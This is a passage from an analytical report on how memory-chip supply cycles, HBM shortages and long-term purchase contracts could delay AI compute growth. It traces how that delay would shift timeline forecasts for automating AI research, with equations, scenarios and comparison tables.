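Neither argument implies that progress would stop. Epoch AI notes that the stock of AI compute would keep growing for years even if yearly spending stayed flat, and that chips would keep improving.

Until about 2028, a leading lab can make up for slow growth in the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by outbidding other users. After that, a shortfall in the world's HBM would reduce the leading labs' compute growth almost one for one, so forecasts of their compute depend more on memory supply in those later years.

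### Timeline models that fix compute in advance

The AI Futures Project's current model forecasts when AI will be able to do all of an AI company's programming, and what happens afterwards. Its central quantity is effective compute, the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the software. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that compute growth may slow as developers reach the limits of chip production, investment or energy. The forecasters account for those limits by setting the leading company's compute year by year, and they assume that growth in both compute and staff slows over time.

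The group updated the model in 2026, and it now estimates the effective compute needed for full automation mainly from how much AI speeds up programmers. But its compute path still dates from December 2025, before Micron announced its first long-term agreements and before most of the rise in memory prices.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduces that model from 33 parameters to 8, which makes the role of compute easier to see. METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Its model has two equations:

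rate of improvement in S = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

S is software efficiency, L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Dividing L by 1 − f accounts for automation. If AI does three-quarters of the tasks, people can concentrate on the remaining quarter and get through four times as much of it. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute matter, and β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find.

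The second equation turns effective compute, C × S, into the share of tasks AI can do. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of them, v is how fast the share responds to effective compute, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises towards 1 without reaching it.

Compute is used to run the experiments that improve software, and it also directly makes the best AI more capable. METR gives compute 65% to 88% of the combined weight of labour and compute in research.

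METR sets compute (C) by a schedule, with growth of 2.6-fold a year until 2029. From 2030, yearly growth falls linearly from 2-fold to 1.25-fold in 2058. METR chose the early rate to match Epoch AI's estimates and the later rates to approximate the AI Futures Project's path. On this schedule, compute grows about 1.9-fold a year in 2035.

The schedule is fixed in the model, so neither more capable AI nor a shortage changes the number of chips. METR runs the model many times with different values for the other main assumptions, such as β and v, but C follows the same path in every run. The spread of dates in its results therefore reflects no uncertainty about supply.

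The early rate is plausible for one leading company even though memory grows more slowly. OpenAI had about 11% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. If the world's total grew 2-fold each year and OpenAI's grew 2.6-fold, OpenAI's share would reach about 31% by the end of 2029. Two companies could both reach that share, but four could not because their shares would total more than 100%.

The later rates look high compared with Europe 2031's forecast, in which growth slows to 1.25-fold by 2031 rather than 2058. Some of the difference arises because Europe 2031 gives its totals as worldwide electrical power, and chips do more with each watt every year. If its growth rates also refer to power, multiplying 1.25 by Dean's 1.35-fold gain in chip efficiency gives about 1.7, still below METR's 2031 figure of just under 2. A leading company could grow at METR's rate only by continuing to increase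 its share of the world total.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) examines how slower compute growth would affect METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI agents complete half the time. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the paper's model, better algorithms come from experiments that need compute, so slower compute growth also slows algorithmic progress. The paper assumes that AI can't keep improving its own software without more hardware. If that assumption is wrong, supply matters much less to the forecast.

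### Timeline models in which spending determines compute

Tom Davidson's compute-centric takeoff model, published in 2023, treats compute as the result of spending. It calculates the computing power available for training by multiplying spending by the computing power each dollar buys, then multiplies the result by software efficiency. In the model, AI gradually takes over tasks in software and hardware research, so progress in AI also improves chips. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that Davidson's original settings gave a date of 2040 for human-level AI. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson expected, and the same model with newer data gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

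GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), an economic model from Epoch AI, goes further by calculating spending rather than taking it as given. As Epoch AI describes it, investment buys compute, which is used to train and run more capable AI. That AI automates work, and the extra output pays for more investment.

In GATE, investors spend as much as the expected returns justify, and the model predicts that investment in compute could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level when Epoch AI released the model. One version of this result was that the best course was to invest $25 trillion immediately, which Epoch AI called dubious in its lead-time article. It added that GATE doesn't explicitly model the delays that arise when one thing must be built before another. Users can switch on optional components that represent real-world frictions.

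GATE's investors, like the growers in Muth's version of the cobweb model, understand the market and so never overbuild. This assumption suits a long-run model but leaves out the kind of shared mistake that has caused memory gluts.

### Omitting the cycle and averaging over it

A smooth forecast can be right on average even though the industry moves in cycles. Suppose additions of compute grow 2.5-fold a year for four good years and only 1.2-fold in a bad fifth year. Over the five years they grow about 47-fold, or 2.16-fold a year on average. A forecaster who uses 2.16 will be too low in the good years, by almost half after four of them, and correct after the fifth. A forecaster who uses 2.5, having measured growth only in the good years, will predict a 98-fold increase over the five years, about twice the actual one.

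A smooth trend line in a forecast can either average over the boom-and-bust cycle or omit it, depending on whether the data behind the growth rate include a downturn. The long-run fall in DRAM prices of about 33% a year is an average over several busts, whereas the data on AI compute growth since 2024 include no downturn.

| Forecast | What stands for supply | Growth assumed | Delay, friction or cycle |
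|---|---|---|---|
| Dean | Chip area times efficiency | Stock grows 2.25-fold a year to 2027, then production slows | None |
| Epoch AI, recent trend | Computing power of chips sold | Additions grow 2.5-fold a year, with no end date | None |
| Epoch AI, lead times | One developer's spending on compute | 2.2-fold a year before delays | About a year's delay per tenfold increase |
| Europe 2031 | Power of all AI data centres | Slows from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold a year by 2031 | Equipment limit, no cycle |
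| METR | A fixed path for compute | 2.6-fold a year to 2029, then 2-fold falling to 1.25-fold by 2058 | None |
| Davidson's model | Spending times computing power per dollar | Depends on AI progress | No cycle |
| GATE | Spending that investors choose | Depends on returns | Optional frictions, no cycle |

METR, Dean and Europe 2031 predict slower growth in later years because of limits on wafers, machines or money, not as an allowance for occasional downturns. These limits hold growth down permanently, whereas a downturn in memory investment lowers output only after about three years, and another boom may follow. A forecaster who expects both would have to subtract the effect of the downturn from growth that the limits have already slowed.

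### What the contracts change in each forecast

The contracts slightly raise the low end of Dean's forecast and of the recent trend extended to 2028. Memory makers have buyers for most of their 2027 output, so they have little reason to cut production before then. The effect is small because bit output usually kept growing in past downturns even without binding contracts. The contracts barely change the high end, because a shortage of cleanrooms limits supply until about 2028.

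The contracts could raise the ceiling on compute supply after 2028, because they have given chipmakers more confidence to order equipment and start fabs. Europe 2031 calculates that part of that gain would be lost because DRAM fabs would take EUV machines from logic fabs.

The contracts could change the long-run growth rate in Epoch AI's lead-time estimate more than in the other forecasts. In that estimate, delays accumulate because investors wait for results before each new round of investment. A five-year purchase commitment, which lasts about as long as a new fab takes to build, lets a memory maker start building without waiting. The contracts therefore remove part of the delay for memory, though not for power plants or data centres. They also remove the check that the delay provided, because builders commit before anyone knows whether the last round of investment paid off.

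The contracts mostly affect how much of the supply a single developer gets. A cloud company with guaranteed memory can serve its largest tenants while others wait, and Anthropic has signed with Micron directly. These arrangements support METR's assumption of 2.6-fold growth for a leading company until 2029, but they leave less for companies without contracts.

In Davidson's model, the contracts would matter by affecting how much computing power each dollar buys. Epoch AI's data show that this improves in bursts. Computing power per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Price ceilings would stop a memory shortage from reducing it, but only for buyers who have them and only for products already on sale. In the basic version of GATE, the contracts would change very little because the model's investors already act as if they knew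 future demand.

METR's model and the AI Futures Project's model need a different range of compute forecasts more than a different central forecast. Contracts should make supply easier to predict until 2028 and harder to predict around 2030 and 2031, when many of them end and the fabs they encouraged reach full output. To represent this, a modeller could draw compute growth after 2029 from a range instead of fixing it. Low growth should tend to occur in the same runs as weak AI revenue, because the companies that signed the memory contracts also pay for the chips.

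## How far a memory downturn would move the forecasts

An ordinary memory downturn would probably delay AI compute by a few months at most. A delay of a year or more would require a collapse in AI spending, which would also cause a memory glut.

### Turning slower growth into a delay

Suppose the world's stock of AI compute normally multiplies by g each year, and a downturn cuts that to h for n years. At the end of the downturn, the stock is hⁿ times its starting size. On the normal trend it would have reached that size after only n × ln h ÷ ln g years, where ln is the natural logarithm. The difference is the delay:

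delay = n × (1 − ln h ÷ ln g)

In Dean's forecast, the stock grows 2.25-fold a year. If growth dropped to 1.3-fold for two years, the stock would be about a third of its forecast size, because (2.25 ÷ 1.3)² is about 3.0. Once growth recovered, the stock would reach each later level about 1.35 years behind the forecast.

On trend, each year's new chips make up 56% of the stock of computing power at the end of that year. For the stock to grow only 1.3-fold the next year, shipments of computing power would have to fall by 46%. Epoch AI finds that each dollar buys about 1.49 times as much computing power as it did the year before, so spending on chips would have to fall by nearly two-thirds. A memory glut couldn't cause this by itself, because memory makers' bit sales still grew strongly in most past downturns for which there is good data.

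The formula also assumes a very fast recovery. For the stock to grow 2.25-fold again in the third year, shipments would have to rise more than fivefold in that year. If shipments instead resumed growing 2.25-fold a year from their depressed level, the stock would keep falling further behind, and the delay would approach 2.4 years.

A given shortfall also takes longer to make up when normal growth is slower. If the stock normally grew 1.7-fold a year, a threefold shortfall would take 2.1 years to make up.

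### Three scenarios to 2031

The scenarios below are illustrations, not forecasts. Each starts with a stock of 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, the level that Epoch AI's recent trend implies. The stock then grows 2.25-fold a year until something interrupts that growth.

In the first scenario, customers take the volumes they contracted for, memory makers keep building, and nothing interrupts growth. The shortage, which Chen reports Samsung expects to last through 2028, eases gradually. This path is already optimistic, because even with chips improving 1.49-fold per dollar each year, spending would have to grow about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, the five largest hyperscalers' capital expenditure would rise from nearly $800 billion in 2026 to more than $6 trillion in 2031.

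The second scenario is an ordinary cycle. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) describes a rally in memory shares that stalled in July as investors began to worry about oversupply. In November, Goldman Sachs cut its target share prices for Samsung and SK hynix, according to a headline on 第一财经. Goldman expected 2027 to be perhaps the tightest year for DRAM supply in fifteen years, but was cautious about 2028.

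If memory prices fall in 2028 and makers cut investment, fabs already under construction would delay the effect on output until 2031. Bit growth would then drop from 22% to 12%, leaving total DRAM output that year 8% lower than it would have been. If HBM uses half the wafers by then and the whole shortfall falls on HBM, AI chip designers would get 16% less of it and ship 16% less computing power. The stock of AI computing power would end 2031 about 9% below trend, a delay of six weeks.

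Later in the 2030s, that delay would grow to nearly half a year if bit growth stayed low for a second year and makers never closed the gap. It could also reach half a year by 2031 if makers responded to the slump by leaving finished cleanrooms empty, because output would then slow in 2029 instead of 2031. Both figures exclude the extra chips companies could buy while memory was cheap, which might cancel the loss.

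In the third scenario, guaranteed sales lead memory makers to overbuild. AI revenue falls short of expectations, buyers stop extending their contracts, and many of the long contracts signed in 2026 expire in late 2030 as new fabs reach full output. In a mild version, companies hold their spending on AI chips at its 2029 level for two years. In a harsh version, they halve it in 2030 and keep it there in 2031.

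| Scenario | Stock at end of 2030 (millions of H100-equivalents) | Stock at end of 2031 | Shortfall in 2031 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts hold | 1,360 | 3,060 | None | None |
| Ordinary cycle | 1,360 | 2,780 | 9% | 0.1 years |
| Mass expiry, spending flat | 1,100 | 1,850 | 40% | 0.6 years |
| Mass expiry, spending halved | 850 | 1,230 | 60% | 1.1 years |

Even in the harsh version, the stock of compute doubles between 2029 and 2031 because chips keep improving and old ones stay in use. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a LessWrong forum discussion, suggests a reduction of similar size. A burst bubble, it says, might leave the compute behind AI models in 2031 at as little as a third of an optimistic projection.

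Memory is plentiful in both versions of the third scenario, and the stock falls behind because buyers spend less. The surplus fabs would help a recovery, since makers could raise output as soon as demand returned, but the fabs they cancelled in 2030 would leave supply lower around 2033.

### From compute to AI progress

A delay in compute matters to timeline models only as far as AI progress depends on compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker tie the two together as closely as possible. Their measure of progress is METR's time horizon, and their model has two equations:

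Y = F(A × C)

rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used to train a model, A is the efficiency of the algorithms, and E is the compute used for experiments. λ sets how much experiments help, and β sets how quickly better algorithms become harder to find. Once growth is steady, algorithmic efficiency grows at λ ÷ β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If a developer's training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of total research compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

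In this model, a temporary slump delays AI agents' time horizons by exactly as long as it delays a developer's research compute. If that compute followed the world stock, the harsh version of the third scenario would delay each time horizon by 1.1 years.

The paper itself finds much longer delays. It assumes that compute follows OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, and that the slower growth never ends. Under these assumptions, AI agents reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. If they have to succeed 80% of the time instead of half, the delay is seven years.

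These delays are longer because the slowdown is permanent. If growth fell from 2.25-fold to 1.5-fold a year and stayed there, all later progress would take twice as long, so a milestone four years away on trend would arrive four years late. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) extends the trend from OpenAI's o1 model, which had a 39-minute time horizon, with a doubling every 218 days, and reaches a one-month horizon after 4.8 years. Halving the starting point would delay that by 218 days, while halving the growth rate would delay it by 4.8 years.

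The evidence for the paper's model is limited. Time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at steady rates until 2025, but any two steady trends are proportional, whether or not one causes the other. Whitfill and colleagues therefore compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share algorithms. Time horizon rose with training compute along a nearly straight line on logarithmic scales. A single slope for all 30 data points explained 91% of the variation within each group of results, and 95% after a correction for how well each model's training data matched its size.

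The line flattened slightly at the top. When the paper's forecast accounted for this, the projected delay in reaching a one-week time horizon rose from two years to seven. If returns to compute are diminishing, the paper's main results understate the delay.

### Whether better algorithms need more compute

The Llama and Qwen test holds algorithms fixed, so it provides no evidence that algorithms improve more slowly when compute growth slows, which is the claim critics of the proportional model dispute.

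METR's simpler model can show how much the answer matters. In the model, a leading developer's compute grows 2.6-fold a year in early 2026 and its software efficiency grows fivefold, so its effective compute grows 13-fold. In the harsh version of the third scenario, a slump leaves the developer with 40% of the compute it planned to have.

| How software progress responds to the slump | Delay in effective compute |
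|---|---|
| It continues at fivefold a year | About 4 months |
| It slows by half as much as compute does | About 8 months |
| It slows in proportion to compute | Nearly 12 months |

So the same loss of hardware costs between four months and a year.

Some evidence supports each end of this range. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with limited access to advanced chips, trained its V3 model in 2.8 million processor-hours. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips. DeepSeek made up the difference with better algorithms. But Epoch AI notes that the most useful of those improvements work best at large scale, so a developer with little compute might not have found them or gained much from them.

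*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) makes the stronger claim that developers who kept increasing their training compute became tens of thousands of times more efficient, while smaller developers' efficiency gains were not much larger than their gains from better hardware. If that is right, a limit on chip supply could slow algorithmic progress substantially. The study covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and developers have since gained a lot from later stages.

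Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that once AI automates AI research, better algorithms could speed up the search for still better ones without more hardware, though it treats a shortage of compute as the best objection to this idea. Whitfill and colleagues say their model stops being accurate once such a feedback loop begins, so a slump in 2031 would matter far less if the loop had already started.

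Including human researchers in the model makes a smaller difference. When Whitfill and colleagues did this and kept staff numbers growing at OpenAI's recent rate, halving compute growth slowed the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* predicts that compute limits will slow the growth of time horizons "somewhat", with more investment in algorithms making up part of the loss. The middle row of the table is closest to this view, though nobody has measured the true figure.

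### How a leading lab could avoid the delay

Leading labs can grow faster than the world's supply of compute for a while, but a slump would bring them to the limit much sooner. In the harsh version of the third scenario, the world's stock doubles in two years. A lab that kept growing 2.6-fold a year over that period would have to raise its share of the stock 3.3-fold. That would take a lab from the 11% that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 to about 37%, and from the 31% that a lab on METR's path would have by the end of 2029 to more than all the compute in the world.

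The leading labs are using up this room now. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's computing bill at close to $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. The later a slump comes, the less room labs will have left to escape it.

Labs can also move chips from serving customers to research. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated that this could let labs keep increasing the compute in their largest training runs fivefold a year for another one or two years, even if their total compute grew more slowly. Like taking a larger share of the world's compute, this gives only a one-time increase.

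A lab with money would also benefit from a slump. Cloud companies would have idle chips and rent them out for less, so the same budget would buy more experiments. Whether labs would have the money depends on what caused the slump.

### When AI revenue falls

Weak AI revenue could cause the memory glut and the cut in compute spending at the same time, and would leave the labs with less money to rent the idle chips. According to one argument in a discussion on Todd's newsletter about AI, a burst AI bubble would slow AI more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet, because AI progress relies on rapid growth in both investment and the number of people in the field, and a crash would interrupt both.

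The argument is weaker if only share prices fall, because companies that still make large profits could keep building data centres, as they could if only memory makers were in trouble. But the largest cloud companies had less room to keep building by 2026, when Epoch AI projected that their capital expenditure would overtake their operating cash flow. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* lists investor sentiment among the most credible reasons AI's growth might deviate from its trend before 2030.

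A forecaster also has to avoid counting weak revenue twice. The AI Futures Project now uses revenue as one of three ways to estimate how close AI is to automating an AI company's programming. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) finds that the leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, which rises about 15 points a year. If revenue fell because AI turned out less useful than expected, the forecast date should move later even if no chipmaker cancelled an order. Lost compute would add a further, smaller delay.

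### How the delay compares with other uncertainties

Changing other assumptions in the timeline models moves the dates much further than a memory downturn would. The 2026 update includes a simple calculation of when AI will fully automate programming. The central estimates of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, are that AI makes programmers twice as fast today, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that full automation corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. On these estimates, the gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

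Kokotajlo treats a speed-up of 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value. The gain would then have to rise from 0.04 to 19, which takes 8.9 doublings, or almost four years. Uncertainty about how much AI helps programmers now therefore shifts the forecast by nearly two years, more than the harshest scenario above does.

METR's median forecast for 99% automation of AI research is mid-2032. METR found that this date depends most on how quickly software improvements become harder to find and how quickly greater capability turns into automation. Setting the first rate near the top of its range moves the date to 2034.

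The largest differences in the forecasts come from the structure of the models. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that rebuilding the model moved the expected date of full coding automation by three to five years, more than all the new evidence since the group's previous forecast. According to METR, changing one parameter in that version, which controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

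| Source of uncertainty | Size |
|---|---|
| Ordinary memory cycle | Six weeks to half a year, in the compute stock |
| Two years of halved spending on AI chips | 4 to 12 months, in effective compute |
| How much AI speeds up programmers today | Nearly 2 years |
| How fast software improvements become harder to find | About 2 years |
| Rebuilding the AI Futures model | 3 to 5 years |
| How time horizons grow in the long run | About 20 years |

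The rows measure delays to different milestones, so only their rough sizes are comparable. Lasting limits on compute are near the bottom of the table. Epoch AI's lead-time argument puts a trillion-dollar cluster five years later than the trend, and the permanent slowdown in Whitfill and colleagues' paper delays a one-month time horizon by four years.

Many forecasts would barely change because the slump would come too late to affect them. In the 2026 update, Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, gives a 60% chance of full coding automation by January 2030, down from the model's 70%. A slump that began that year couldn't move his median, which falls before 2030. It could only delay automation in the remaining 40% of cases, where the date is already very uncertain. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, another forecaster, had a median of mid-2032 and gave a 10% chance that full automation would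 come after 2085.

METR's median of mid-2032 is more exposed, because a slump in 2030 and 2031 would fall just before it. The harsh version of the third scenario would delay that date to between late 2032 and mid-2033.
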